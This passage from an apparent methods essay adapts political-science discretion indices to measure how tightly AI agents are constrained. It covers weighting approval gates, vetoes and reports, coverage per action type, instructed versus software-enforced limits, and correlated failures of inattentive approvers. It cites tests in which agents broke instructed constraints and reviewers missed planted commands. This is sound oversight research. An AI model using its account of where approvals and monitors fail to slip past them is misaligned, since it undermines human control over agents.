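The European list keeps ten of the American categories and leaves out appointment limits, direct oversight and compensations. "Legislative action possible" replaces the legislative veto. "Executive action possible" is new and pairs with "executive action required" to match the legislative pair. Some of the changes probably reflect the EU's institutions. For example, national authorities do much of the work of carrying out EU laws, and the EU's legislators have little say over whom those authorities employ.

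"Executive action possible" would be useful for AI agents too. The original list separates approval by the principal from approval by another employee or an automated reviewer, but has only one category for powers to cancel. A coder using the European list could record whether the finance director can cancel an order separately from whether a security team can.

The European researchers also calculated two constraint ratios for each law, one for the European Commission and one for national authorities. A firm whose main agent and sub-agents have different limits could likewise calculate a separate ratio for each. The researchers kept appeals procedures among the twelve categories for the Commission, although no law in Franchino's data imposed one on it. This supports keeping public hearings in the ratio's denominator for agents that will never hold one.

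One drawback of adding a category is that coders have to tell it apart from the old ones. Franchino and colleagues examined 16 programs that Anastasopoulos and Bertelli had trained in 2020 to recognize ten of the twelve categories, and only five performed well. Franchino and colleagues suggest that "executive action possible" and "executive action required" are easy to confuse because laws describe them in similar words. Merging the two categories would be one solution, but it would change the constraint ratio.

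The size of that change depends on what the agent has. The table shows the purchasing agent's discretion under several lists, with r = 0.60 in every case.

| List | f | Discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Original fourteen | 7/14 | 0.300 |
| Fifteenth category added, agent lacks it | 7/15 | 0.320 |
| Fifteenth category added, agent has it | 8/15 | 0.280 |
| Two categories merged, agent has both | 6/13 | 0.323 |
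| Two categories merged, agent has one | 7/13 | 0.277 |

The agent is the same in the first two rows, but adding a category it doesn't satisfy makes it look freer. A firm that wanted its agent to look tightly controlled could therefore add categories the agent already satisfies, or drop those it doesn't. Scores based on different lists also aren't directly comparable. Five constraints give an f of 0.36 on the American list and 0.42 on the European one.

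The main score should keep the original fourteen categories. Coders who want to include live supervision should publish a second score with a denominator of fifteen, rescore every deployment in the comparison, and settle the longer list before looking at any results. If they also publish the full sheet of present and absent categories, readers who prefer another list can calculate their own score.

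## Choosing weights for the fourteen categories

A weekly report and a manager's consent to every payment each lower an agent's discretion score by r/14, although the second usually restricts the agent far more. Unequal weights could correct this. The weighted constraint ratio would be:

f = total weight of the categories present ÷ total weight of all fourteen

Discretion would still be r × (1 − f), and equal weights would give the original score. But it is hard to justify any particular set of weights.

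Equal weights also need a justification. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD published in 2008, treats weights as value judgments regardless of the method used to set them. Most composite indicators use equal weights, and the handbook warns that this can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the choice.

Equal weights can also favor one kind of control simply because the list divides it into more categories. Three of the fourteen categories, the two kinds of required approval and the veto, let someone else block or cancel a decision, and together they get 21 percent of the weight. Reports, audits, hearings, appeals and compensations rarely stop a decision, but these five categories get 36 percent.

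### The factor analysis behind equal weights

Epstein and O'Halloran defended equal weights with a factor analysis. They calculated correlations for all 91 pairs of the fourteen categories, measuring how strongly the two categories in each pair tended to appear in the same laws. They then looked for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations. One factor might be Congress's wish to control the executive, which would make every kind of constraint more likely.

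If there is only one factor, a category's loading is its correlation with that factor. In Epstein and O'Halloran's analysis, the loadings run from 0.26 for exemptions to 0.54 for reporting requirements, with a mean of 0.39. All fourteen are positive, so the categories tend to appear together. Epstein and O'Halloran took this as support for adding them with equal weights.

This argument has some merit. Under a one-factor model, the expected correlation between two categories is the product of their loadings, so loadings averaging 0.39 imply a typical correlation of about 0.15. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistently items measure the same thing, is then 14 × 0.15 ÷ (1 + 13 × 0.15) = 0.71. Researchers often accept values above 0.7, so the count seems to be a reasonably good measure of whatever the categories have in common.

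Unequal weights can also make little difference to a sum. Stata's *Factor analysis*, a page about a statistics program, gives an example with eight medical symptoms in 3,046 patients. The factor analysis gave backache a weight of 0.56 and coughing only 0.04, yet the resulting score had a correlation of 0.93 with a scale that counted all eight symptoms equally. Even with a correlation that high, the two scores could rank many pairs of patients in opposite orders, so the choice of weights could still matter to a firm choosing between two agents.

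### Testing the inference

Squaring a loading gives the share of a category's variation that the factor explains, and the remainder is the category's uniqueness. Epstein and O'Halloran's uniqueness values average about 0.85, so the common factor explains only about 15 percent of the variation. Values above 0.6 usually count as high, according to Stata's manual page for *factor*. Reporting requirements have the highest loading, 0.54, and even their uniqueness is 1 − 0.54² = 0.71.

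Uniqueness can come from coding errors or from something real that only one category captures. According to the manual, the higher a category's uniqueness, the more likely it is that error is not the only cause. The categories therefore probably have less in common than a simple count suggests.

The 15 percent figure may be somewhat too low, because ordinary correlations work badly for yes-or-no items with very different frequencies. Rulemaking requirements appear in 79 percent of the laws and direct oversight in 7 percent. Even if every law with direct oversight also had a rulemaking requirement, their correlation would be only 0.14. Researchers can instead use tetrachoric correlations, which assume that each yes-or-no item reflects an underlying continuous scale and estimate the correlation between those scales. Unequal frequencies probably don't explain the low loading for exemptions,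 though, since exemptions appear in nearly half of the laws.

Epstein and O'Halloran also report a test of one factor against more than one, χ²(77) = 170.82. They read it as support for a single factor, but a value this high is usually read as evidence against one. The test starts from the hypothesis that one factor is enough, and according to the documentation for JMP, another statistics program, rejecting such a hypothesis indicates that more factors might be required. If one factor were enough, the statistic would average 77 and exceed about 98 only one time in twenty, so a value of 170.82 would be very unlikely.

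The degrees of freedom identify this as the test against more factors. With fourteen categories and one factor, that test has ((14 − 1)² − (14 + 1)) ÷ 2 = 77 degrees of freedom, while a test against no factors has 14. The two would be easy to confuse because older versions of Stata printed their results on adjacent lines. A large value on the test against no factors would have supported a common factor.

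One factor may still be an acceptable simplification, but this test isn't evidence for it. With 257 laws, the test can detect fairly small departures from the model. The root mean square error of approximation, which adjusts for sample size, is about 0.07 here, and researchers often tolerate values up to 0.08. An analyst quoted in the Stata manual called a milder rejection (p = 0.009) weak evidence for another factor and pointed out that no model fits perfectly.

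Even with a better fit, the loadings couldn't determine the weights, because they show which constraints appear together, not how much each one restricts. The European Commission handbook gives the same warning about correlations in general. Weights proportional to the loadings would give reporting requirements the most weight, about twice as much as exemptions, although a report doesn't prevent any action by itself.

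The problem could be worse for AI agents because platforms bundle controls. Suppose half of 100 deployments run on a platform that turns on weekly reports and expiry dates by default, and the other half have neither. Owners add approval gates to half of the deployments in each group. Reports and expiry dates then have a correlation of 1, and approval gates are uncorrelated with both. A factor analysis would find a strong common factor, the choice of platform, on which approval gates have a loading of zero.

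Correlation can be a reason to reduce a category's weight. If two categories nearly always appear together because they measure the same thing, counting both gives that thing double weight. The European Commission handbook gives the example of the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website, two measures of readiness for online business that had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. The handbook leaves open whether they deserve less weight, because they might still measure different things. Claude Code's automatic review mode raises the same question because it satisfies two categories, with the reviewer's consent as the main control and the user's as a fallback. Someone has to judge whether these are two restrictions or one, because correlation alone can't show which.

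### More delegation, more constraints

Laws that delegated more also tended to carry more kinds of constraint. The correlation between the delegation ratio and the constraint ratio is 0.255, which is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 257 laws. But the relationship is modest, and either ratio accounts for only 6.5 percent of the variation in the other.

An agent can therefore have wide authority even when it is subject to many kinds of control. The purchasing agent, with r = 0.60 and seven categories, has a discretion score of 0.30. An agent with r = 0.30 and only three categories has less discretion, at 0.30 × 11/14 = 0.24. A vendor that advertises many safeguards may still be selling an agent with wide authority.

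Exemptions have the lowest loading, which fits the suspicion that an exemption is partly a decision Congress kept for itself. This would be a reasonable argument for weighting exemptions less in a study of laws, but it is weaker for agents, whose exemptions can affect the score only through the constraint ratio.

### Ranking controls by strictness

The simplest alternative is to rank the categories by how much they restrict an agent and turn the ranks into points. Epstein and O'Halloran had part of such a ranking, since they thought approval within the executive restricts an agency less than approval by Congress.

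Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti used both graded scores and weights in their 1992 index of central bank independence. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a term of under four years scores 0, and terms of intermediate length score in between. They chose the weights themselves and gave half of the total to limits on lending to the government. Graded scores could also distinguish a one-hour time limit on an AI agent from a ten-year one, which score the same under Epstein and O'Halloran's index.

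A possible ranking for AI agents has three tiers:

- **Top:** the principal's approval, another party's approval, and vetoes
- **Middle:** rulemaking requirements, spending limits, time limits, exemptions and appointment limits
- **Bottom:** consultation, reports, direct oversight, hearings, appeals and compensations

A ranking gives the order of the tiers but not the distances between them. Suppose two agents both have r = 0.60. Agent A has only the three controls in the top tier, and Agent B has only reports, direct oversight and an appeals procedure.

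| Points for top, middle and bottom tiers | Discretion of A | Discretion of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (original index) | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.384 | 0.528 | 0.144 |
| 9, 3, 1 | 0.263 | 0.563 | 0.300 |

The last two rows use the same ranking, but the difference between the agents is more than twice as large in the third row. Someone who agrees with the tiers still has no reason to prefer one set of points over the other. The tiers are also debatable, because a very low spending limit could easily restrict an agent more than a veto over one minor type of action.

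### Asking experts

A panel of experts could set the weights. In the budget allocation method, each expert divides a fixed number of points, such as 100, among the categories. The European Commission handbook recommends this method for at most ten to twelve indicators, because longer lists can cause serious cognitive stress. Fourteen categories slightly exceed that limit. Averaging the experts' points can also hide disagreement. If half the panel gives approval gates 30 points and the other half gives them 2, the average is 16, which matches nobody's opinion.

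Comparing two items at a time is easier. Lowande and Shipan (2021) used this method in *Where Is Presidential Power?* to estimate how much discretion US presidents have in 54 policy areas. They recruited scholars of politics, law, history and other fields, showed each one twenty random pairs of areas, and asked them to pick the area in each pair where the president has more discretion. A statistical model then placed all 54 areas on one scale and estimated the uncertainty of each position.

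The results matched the theory. Presidents had more discretion in foreign policy than in domestic policy, and acted alone more often where they had more discretion. This is encouraging, though the experts may have judged discretion partly by remembering where presidents had acted alone.

For the fourteen constraint categories, 30 experts who each judged twenty pairs would make 600 comparisons, or between six and seven for each of the 91 pairs. In a common version of the model, the chance that experts choose category i over category j is:

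w(i) ÷ (w(i) + w(j))

If experts rate approval gates as more restrictive than reports 80 percent of the time, the gates get four times the weight. But this ratio depends on how often the experts agree, not on how large they think the difference is. If every expert thinks that the principal's approval restricts an agent slightly more than a veto does, the model will estimate an enormous gap between the two.

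Experts could instead compare whole deployments. One purchasing agent might have only an approval gate, and another might have reports, audits and an expiry date. The expert would pick the agent with more freedom, and a model would estimate the weights from many such choices. Researchers call this conjoint analysis. It suits the index because the weights in a sum determine how much of one control can substitute for another. If a gate has a weight of 3 and a report has a weight of 1, three controls as weak as a report can replace a gate. The European Commission's *Step 5*, a set of training slides on weighting, calls this "implicit importance" and distinguishes it from the "explicit importance" that people usually think they are assigning.

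The weights would depend on who was on the panel. Lowande and Shipan found their experts through a professional association, academic journals and recommendations, but there is no comparably settled group of experts on the control of AI agents. Engineers who sell automated reviewers might rate them highly, and auditors might favor audits. Opinions could also go out of date as agents and reviewers improve. Anyone using such weights should therefore publish the date of the survey and who was on the panel.

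### Latent-trait models

In a latent-trait model, also called an item response model, each deployment has a hidden level of control. The model estimates this level from the categories present in the deployment, and also estimates how strongly each category's presence depends on it. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop used such a model in 2012 to measure the formal independence of regulatory agencies. Political scientists also use these models to combine expert ratings. In a 2008 survey that Lowande and Shipan cite, Joshua Clinton and David Lewis asked experts whether various government agencies leaned liberal, conservative or neither way.

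These models give a margin of error for each deployment and can handle categories for which a coder found no information, but they don't do much to solve the weighting problem. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, two deployments with the same number of categories always receive the same estimate, which amounts to equal weights. A more flexible version gives more weight to categories that are closely related to the hidden trait. Those weights come from patterns of co-occurrence, as factor loadings do, so the bundled platform controls would cause the same trouble.

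The models also need data from many deployments. No such dataset exists for AI agents, and estimates from ten or twenty deployments would be very unstable.

### Weights by frequency

In *Joint bodies in the European Union's international agreements*, Gastinger and Dür (2021) studied how much discretion the European Commission has in committees of officials from the EU and other countries. They identified five features that affect this discretion and, according to Franchino and colleagues, weighted each by how often it appeared.

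A coder can calculate frequency weights easily and without consulting experts. However, a common control does not obviously restrict an agent more than a rare one. One could just as well argue that principals save their strictest controls for unusual cases, and so weight each category by the inverse of its frequency. The table applies both rules to the share of the 257 US laws that contain each category.

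| Category | Equal weights | Weighted by frequency | Weighted by inverse frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of required approval and the veto, together | 21% | 8% | 34% |
| Rulemaking requirements | 7% | 18% | 2% |
| Reporting requirements | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Public hearings | 7% | 3% | 11% |
| Direct oversight | 7% | 2% | 19% |

Weighting by frequency gives rulemaking requirements more than twice the combined weight of the three controls that can block or cancel a decision. Weighting by inverse frequency gives direct oversight the most weight of any category, because Congress rarely wrote audits into these laws. Both rules give public hearings the same weight as required approval by Congress, since each appears in about 12 percent of laws.

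Frequencies also change for reasons unrelated to strictness. If a large platform made weekly reports the default, reports would become more common and their weight would rise, even though each report would restrict its agent no more than before.

### Weights from observed effects

Software records what an agent tries to do and what happens next, so a coder could weight each control by the share of actions it stops. Cursor's automated reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews. A report blocks no actions, so its weight would be zero unless the coder also counted actions people reversed or permissions they changed after reading it.

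This method has the advantage of using evidence about agents, but it can give a low weight to a strict limit that the agent has learned to respect. If an agent knows that software refuses any purchase over $50, it may never attempt one, so the software never blocks a purchase even though the limit affects many of the agent's choices. Vetoes that work mainly as a threat would look useless for the same reason.

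Comparisons between deployments can also mislead. Principals may add more controls to agents with more authority, as Congress did with agencies. Agents with approval gates might then cause more damage than agents without them because they handle larger sums. The European Commission slides list regression among the statistical methods for setting weights, but a regression would need to account for the difference in authority before its results could serve as weights.

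An experiment would avoid both problems. The coder could prepare a fixed list of actions, turn on one control at a time in a test copy of the deployment, and send every action through it. Each control's weight would be the share of actions it stops. The list would have to include actions the agent rarely proposes, because discretion concerns what an agent may do as well as what it usually does.

In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated reviewer refused 89 percent of them and people refused 13.6 percent. Weights based on these rates would give the reviewer about six and a half times the weight of the user's approval, reversing the order that Epstein and O'Halloran's reasoning suggests. A single test is not enough to justify that ratio, but it shows that formal rank is a poor guide to what an approver stops.

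Weights from such tests would also make the index partly a measure of how attentive the people approving actions were at the time, rather than of formal freedom alone.

### Why an approval gate might deserve more weight than a report

There is still a good argument for weighting approval gates and vetoes more heavily than reporting requirements, and it doesn't depend on counting refusals. An agent has discretion over an action if its decision determines what happens. Under an approval gate, someone else must also agree. Under a veto, the agent's decision stands only if nobody cancels it. A reporting requirement leaves the agent's decision in place, and any restriction comes later, from a separate power that the principal may not use.

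The gap is probably wider for AI agents than for officials, because a duty to report is less likely to make an agent choose more carefully. Someone could train or instruct an agent to behave as if its reports mattered, but the restriction would then depend on the agent's compliance.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about giving the gate a heavier weight. First, it deserves that weight only for the actions it covers, but the index records a gate as present even if it covers one action type out of twelve. A report on everything the agent does could deserve more weight than a gate on one trivial operation. Second, the extra weight is justified only if the approver pays attention. If an approver accepts nearly everything, the agent decides what happens in practice, whatever the permission file requires.

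Franchino and colleagues accept that some constraints restrict more than others, but consider weights difficult to assign in practice. That seems right. The argument from control over the outcome supports putting gates and vetoes in a higher tier, but it doesn't establish whether they should count twice as much as a report or twenty times as much.

### How the stakes change the weights

The benefit of a control depends on how many mistakes it reveals and how much of the loss someone can still prevent by then. A weekly report, for example, may arrive in time to correct a mistaken order for paper but too late to recover a bank transfer.

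In the invented example below, an approver notices 60 percent of mistakes before they take effect. A manager with a two-hour veto window notices 40 percent, and the reader of a weekly report notices 50 percent. By the time the report arrives, the firm can recover 90 percent of the loss on a paper order but only 5 percent of the loss on a transfer.

| Control | Loss prevented, paper orders | Loss prevented, bank transfers |
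|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | 60% | 60% |
| Veto on queued actions | 40% | 40% |
| Weekly report | 45% | 2.5% |

For paper orders, the gate prevents only a third more loss than the report, and the report prevents slightly more than the veto. For bank transfers, the gate prevents 24 times as much as the report. If the approver caught mistakes as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught the planted command, the gate would prevent about 14 percent of the loss in both columns. It would then prevent less than the report for paper orders but still several times more for transfers.

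No single set of weights fits both tasks. A coder could use different weights for each, but then a score of 0.40 would mean different things for the agent that buys paper and the agent that moves money. Weights based on losses would also make the index measure how well a deployment limits damage rather than how much freedom the agent has, though the former may be more useful to know.

Another option is to include the stakes in the measure of delegation. *The Constraining Power of the Purse* (Bolton and Thrower 2015) adds up the money Congress lets an agency spend and adjusts the total for the number of pages of instructions on how to use it. If two agencies have the same budget, the one with fewer pages of instructions has more discretion. For an AI agent, the coder could state how much money the agent can move through each type of action delegated to it. This would distinguish the two agents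 without changing the weight of a report, although money is a poor measure of what an agent could do by deleting or disclosing records. Counting pages also treats a page of minor instructions the same as a page of strict prohibitions.

Bolton and Thrower also give a reason to put more effort into finding constraints than into refining weights. The 1961 appropriation for inter-American programs is one of the two laws with a discretion score of 1.00, but a Senate committee asked in its report on the law for twice-yearly reports on the program's loans. Counting that requirement would lower the score to 0.93 with equal weights, or to 0.96 with tier weights of 3, 2 and 1. Missing the constraint causes a larger error than choosing the wrong set of weights from these two.

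For most purposes, the main score should keep equal weights. No set of weights has a strong justification yet, but equal weights allow comparison with the scores of laws. The coder should add a second score with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for the three tiers. The coder should settle these weights, like any change to the list of categories, before looking at any results.

The second score still lets weak controls make up for a missing strong one. With r = 0.60, an agent with all six bottom-tier controls scores 0.60 × 19/25 = 0.46, while an agent with only an approval gate scores 0.60 × 22/25 = 0.53, so the first agent counts as more constrained. If the agent moves large sums, few principals would accept the six weak controls in place of the approval gate. When a gain on one measure can't make up for a loss on another, the European Commission handbook recommends methods that don't let the two offset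 each other. A simple version for agents is to list, next to the score, every high-stakes action type that has neither an approval gate nor a working veto.

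## Counting coverage, combining the scores and comparing two agents

An approval gate lowers an agent's discretion score by r/14 whether it applies to one of the action types delegated to the agent or to all of them. Coverage is the share of delegated action types to which a constraint applies. Taking coverage into account can reverse the ranking of two agents, and the gap between their scores depends heavily on how much weight the coder gives each constraint.

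### Types of constraint and uses of constraint

Researchers who study EU laws have faced the same problem. Franchino and colleagues compared two constraint ratios for major laws adopted between 1958 and 2016:

- By types: kinds of constraint present ÷ 12, the number of categories on the European list
- By uses: total number of constraints of any kind ÷ number of major provisions

The ratio by types, the European version of Epstein and O'Halloran's ratio, counts each type of constraint once, however often it appears. For example, an early regulation against discriminatory freight rates required the European Commission to consult the Council before postponing a deadline and to consult the member states before penalizing a carrier. These two requirements count as one. The count would have been the same if the Commission could have penalized carriers without consulting anyone, even though it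 would then have had more freedom.

The two ratios often diverge. Their correlation is 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities, and it falls to 0.57 and 0.38 in the more recent dataset. Directive 2013/36, on the supervision of banks, is an extreme case. It contains seven of the twelve kinds of constraint on national authorities, so it scores 7/12, or 0.58, by types, and no law in the data scores higher. But it has 551 provisions and uses those constraints only 22 times, so it scores 22/551, or 0.04, by uses. Short laws that repeat one kind of constraint show the opposite pattern. The directives on nurses and midwives score 0.08 by types and between 0.36 and 0.38 by uses.

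Franchino and colleagues prefer to count uses of constraints rather than kinds. Longer laws tend to contain more kinds, and in a count of kinds each new one raises the ratio by 0.08, regardless of how long the law is or how little of it the constraint affects. Coding mistakes also change the ratio less in a count of uses, because one wrongly marked use changes it by one divided by the number of provisions, which is less than 0.08 in 92 percent of the laws.

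The argument about long laws applies equally to agents with many tools. The argument about mistakes is weaker, because an agent's list of action types is often much shorter than a law. With 20 action types, one mistaken use changes f by 0.05, slightly less than the 0.07 change from a mistaken category, but with five action types it changes f by 0.20.

Counting uses also takes more work, but software can do some of it. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying delegation and constraints in legislative texts*, used grammatical rules to find individual delegating and constraining provisions in 9,319 EU laws. An agent's permission file already contains much of the same detail if it lists limits tool by tool.

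### Constraints on the whole deployment

*Measuring actual discretion of the European Commission* (Gastinger and Heldt, 2022) separates "universal" constraints, which affect a whole act of delegation, from "specific" constraints, which are tied to single provisions. Its example is the EU's 2014 regulation on development aid. The regulation expired in 2020, which is a universal time limit, so recording it once is enough. The European Parliament and the Council could also revoke the Commission's delegated powers in four areas of cooperation. That constraint is specific, because the Commission would have been freer if they could revoke its powers in only two of those areas.

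A coder can record both kinds of constraint on one sheet, with a row for each action type delegated to the agent. The coder marks a universal constraint in every row, which gives it a coverage of 100 percent, and a specific constraint only in the rows it affects. Under the rule proposed here, one use means one category in one row, so two different reports on the same action type count as one use.

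### The coding sheet for two invented agents

Agents A and B are invented examples that buy supplies for two similar firms. They have the same 20 action types, and each agent is allowed to decide the same eight of them, so r = 8/20 = 0.40 for both. Staff or fixed settings decide the other twelve.

| Delegated action type | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Place an order | Spending limit | Approval; spending limit |
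| Pay an invoice | Reporting (instructed) | Approval; spending limit |
| Add a supplier | Consultation (instructed) | Approval (instructed) |
| Drop a supplier | Appeals procedure | Approval (instructed) |
| Cancel an order | Time limit | Approval (instructed) |
| Reschedule a delivery | Rulemaking requirement (instructed) | Veto |
| Edit a supplier's record | Exemption | Veto |
| Change a stock target | None | Veto |
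| Categories present | 7 | 3 |
| Uses | 7 | 10 |

"Approval" means the consent of B's principal, a manager who also holds the veto. Software notifies the manager of each action in the last three rows and can undo the action for a day afterward. Every constraint not marked "instructed" is enforced.

The original index counts categories:

- A: f = 7/14 = 0.50, so d = 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20
- B: f = 3/14 = 0.21, so d = 0.40 × 0.79 = 0.31

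Counting uses per action type, as Franchino and colleagues do for provisions, reverses the order:

- A: f = 7/20 = 0.35, so d = 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.26
- B: f = 10/20 = 0.50, so d = 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

The count of uses is more accurate here. A has many kinds of constraints, but each covers only one of its eight delegated action types, and nothing limits how it changes stock targets. The manager has a chance to stop or undo every one of B's eight actions.

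Counting uses also has faults. Suppose A's time limit ended all its authority on 31 March, not only its authority to cancel orders. If the coder enters the limit in all eight rows, A has 14 uses, f is 0.70 and discretion falls to 0.12, below B's 0.20. If the coder counts it once, as Gastinger and Heldt's reasoning would allow, A stays at 0.26. Which agent has more discretion then depends on how the coder counts a single time limit.

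If A's reporting requirement covered all eight rows as well, A would have 21 uses and f would be 1.05. Discretion would be −0.02, although A could still decide everything it decided before. The denominator also includes action types that staff handle, so adding twenty more of them would halve A's f to 0.175, even though its constraints would still cover seven of the eight decisions it makes.

Adding up coverage avoids negative scores. Each of A's seven constraints covers one-eighth of the delegated types. B's approval gate covers five-eighths, its veto three-eighths and its spending limit two-eighths. Dividing the sum by fourteen gives:

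- A: f = 0.875/14 = 0.063, so d = 0.375
- B: f = 1.25/14 = 0.089, so d = 0.364

B comes out only slightly lower. This method can't capture how much a single strong constraint matters. An agent that needed approval for every action would have an f of only 1/14 and would keep 93 percent of its measured discretion. Weighting the three tiers of strictness 3, 2 and 1 helps only a little, since the same agent would still keep 88 percent.

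### Multiplying what each constraint leaves free

The coder can instead ask how much freedom each constraint leaves the agent over one action type. If a constraint has a weight w between 0 and 1, it removes that share of the freedom and leaves 1 − w. A second constraint then removes a share of what remains. For each delegated action type:

free share = (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × …

Discretion is the sum of the free shares divided by the number of action types on the whole list. An action type with no constraint contributes 1, and one that the agent doesn't decide contributes 0.

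This example uses assumed weights of 0.9 for approval, 0.6 for a veto, 0.4 for a spending limit and 0.1 for every other constraint.

| Delegated action type | A: free share | B: free share |
|---|---|---|
| Place an order | 1 − 0.4 = 0.60 | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 |
| Pay an invoice | 1 − 0.1 = 0.90 | 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 |
| Add a supplier | 0.90 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.10 |
| Drop a supplier | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Cancel an order | 0.90 | 0.10 |
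| Reschedule a delivery | 0.90 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Edit a supplier's record | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Change a stock target | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 7.00 | 1.62 |
| Sum ÷ 20 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Agent A keeps 7.00/8, or 87.5 percent, of the freedom it was given, and agent B keeps about 20 percent. The score can't fall below zero, because no free share can be negative. It also doesn't depend on how many categories are on the list, so adding a fifteenth that neither agent has wouldn't change it. A's universal time limit also causes less trouble, since entering it in all eight rows lowers A's score only from 0.35 to 0.32.

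Most of the gap between the agents comes from the assumed weights. If each constraint had a weight of 1/14, A would score 0.375 and B 0.365, almost the same as when the coder adds up coverage. Multiplication changes the score only where constraints overlap, which happens in two of B's rows. If the coder added the weights within each row and stopped at zero, B would score 0.075 instead of 0.081, and A's score wouldn't change.

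A drawback of this method is that the absolute sizes of the weights matter, not just their proportions. Halving all four weights raises B's score from 0.08 to 0.23, whereas it would not change a weighted sum divided by the total weight. A coder may be able to defend the claim that an approval requirement restricts an agent more than a reporting requirement, but have no evidence that the approval requirement removes 90 percent of the agent's freedom.

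### Constraints that fail together

Multiplication assumes that each constraint works equally well whether or not the others have failed. This is reasonable for B's orders, where a manager reads the request and software checks the price, but wrong when one inattentive person is responsible for both approving and vetoing an action.

If each of two checks on its own catches 40 percent of bad orders, the share that gets past both depends on how many of the same bad orders they catch.

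| Relation between the checks | Bad orders that pass both |
|---|---|
| Each catches orders that the other misses | 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 20% |
| Independent of each other | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| One manager, attentive half the time | 52% |
| Both catch exactly the same orders | 60% |

In the third row, the manager catches 80 percent of bad orders at each check when attentive and none otherwise. Over both checks, an attentive manager misses 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent and an inattentive one misses 100 percent, for an average of 52 percent. Multiplying the two checks' average miss rates would therefore overstate the protection from the second check.

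The table also shows that adding weights within a row is correct if the constraints never overlap, and multiplying is correct if they are independent. If they overlap completely, only the stronger one has any effect.

When several constraints on an action type depend on the same person, model or message, the proposed rule is to keep only the strongest. Suppose B's firm gave the manager a veto over the five action types that already need the manager's approval. Counted by uses, f would rise from 10/20 to 15/20 and discretion would halve, from 0.20 to 0.10. Multiplication would lower B's score from 0.081 to 0.068. Under the proposed rule, the score would stay at 0.081, which slightly overstates B's freedom if the manager sometimes notices a mistake on a second look.

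A report and a veto can depend on the same message. If a daily report is the only notice the manager receives, the manager can't use the veto when that report is missing, so the coder should keep only the veto in that row.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, faced a similar problem when scoring whether agents follow a procedure. Their score is the share of the total rule weight that belongs to rules the agent didn't break. They warn that equal weights can make the score brittle, because one arithmetic error early in a task can break every later rule that depends on the result. So they sorted the rules into six layers and gave little weight to the layer that such errors affect most. About 73 percent of the total weight went to rules on the order and number of tool calls.

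Constraints can also be stronger together than multiplication implies. A limit of $2,000 a month for each supplier doesn't cap the total the agent can pay that supplier, and neither does an end date after three months, but together they cap it at $6,000. The coder should give that figure in a note, because the score won't reflect it.

All of B's rows also share a weakness, because they depend on one manager. If the manager approves everything unread and never uses the veto, only the two spending limits still restrict B, and its score rises to 0.36, slightly above A's 0.35. If the manager is away, the five gated actions stop, but the three actions under the veto go ahead unchecked. B's average of 0.08 doesn't show either possibility, so the coder should note how many rows depend on one person.

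### Discounting instructed constraints

So far, an instruction to ask for approval has counted as much as software that blocks the action. The coder can reduce the instruction's weight with a factor q, the share of the constraint's effect that the coder credits. The free share becomes 1 − q × w. For an instructed approval gate with q = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 instead of 0.10. Enforced constraints keep q = 1.

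Tests of agents give some guidance on q. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models tasks across simulated services such as email and payments, with added instructions on how to carry them out. The best model for each kind of instruction broke 1.8 percent of the requirements on the order of actions and 10.0 percent of the requirements on process, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. These figures would suggest a q of about 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The rates probably overstate failure in ordinary work, because the annotators designed the instructions to make a strong model fail. They could also understate it, because they are the best results and a deployment may use a weaker model.

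Checking only an agent's results would miss many of these breaches. In 30.6 percent of the failed attempts at tasks with added instructions, the agent met every requirement for the outcome but broke an instruction along the way.

Limits on quantity may need a lower q. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, found that models broke limits on the number of tool calls especially often. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 complied better with limits on particular tools but exceeded the overall limit more often, perhaps because it explored more. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so the violation rates may be out of date.

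Repeating the instruction doesn't prevent every violation. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), researchers reminded agents of their constraints at every step, and the agents still broke some of them. The violation rate fell when an outside monitor predicted a breach and intervened, for example by replacing the agent's output with that of a second model used only to comply with the constraints.

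Elkoussy and Perez's experiments include a control that falls between the two labels. Their software blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments. Because the agent can lift the limit alone, the control counts as instructed under the coding rule used here. But the models rarely repeated a blocked call unchanged, which justifies a q close to 1.

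They also point out that software can't block an agent from breaching a duty to do something later. If A must report each payment after making it, nobody can establish that A has broken the rule until the run ends. Software that checks A's payments therefore doesn't turn the reporting duty into an enforced constraint, but a separate program that sends the report would.

The table applies the same q to every instructed constraint on the coding sheet, of which each agent has three.

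| Credit for instructed constraints (q) | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.350 | 0.081 |
| 90% | 0.352 | 0.095 |
| 50% | 0.358 | 0.149 |
| 0% | 0.365 | 0.216 |

B's score nearly triples between the first row and the last, while A's barely changes. B relies on instructions for strong constraints, and A relies on them only for weak ones. B still has less discretion than A in every row, but the gap is much smaller by the last one.

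The original index would not show this change in B. If the coder struck out all the instructed entries, B would still have three categories, because software enforces approval for orders and payments, and its discretion by types would stay at 0.31. A would lose three categories, and its score would rise from 0.20 to 0.29.

A q of 0.90 is reasonable for routine actions, where an occasional breach does little harm. For an action that the firm can't tolerate even once, the coder should use the bottom row, because small failure rates add up over many opportunities.

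### Testing whether the order holds

The assumed weights could be badly wrong, so the coder should find out which other weights would change the conclusion. The easiest test is to vary one weight at a time, but here that makes the conclusion look more secure than it is. Even with the weight for approval set to zero, A still scores higher than B, at 0.35 to 0.27. Changing a single weight could put A below B only if the weight for "other" constraints were raised above 0.99.

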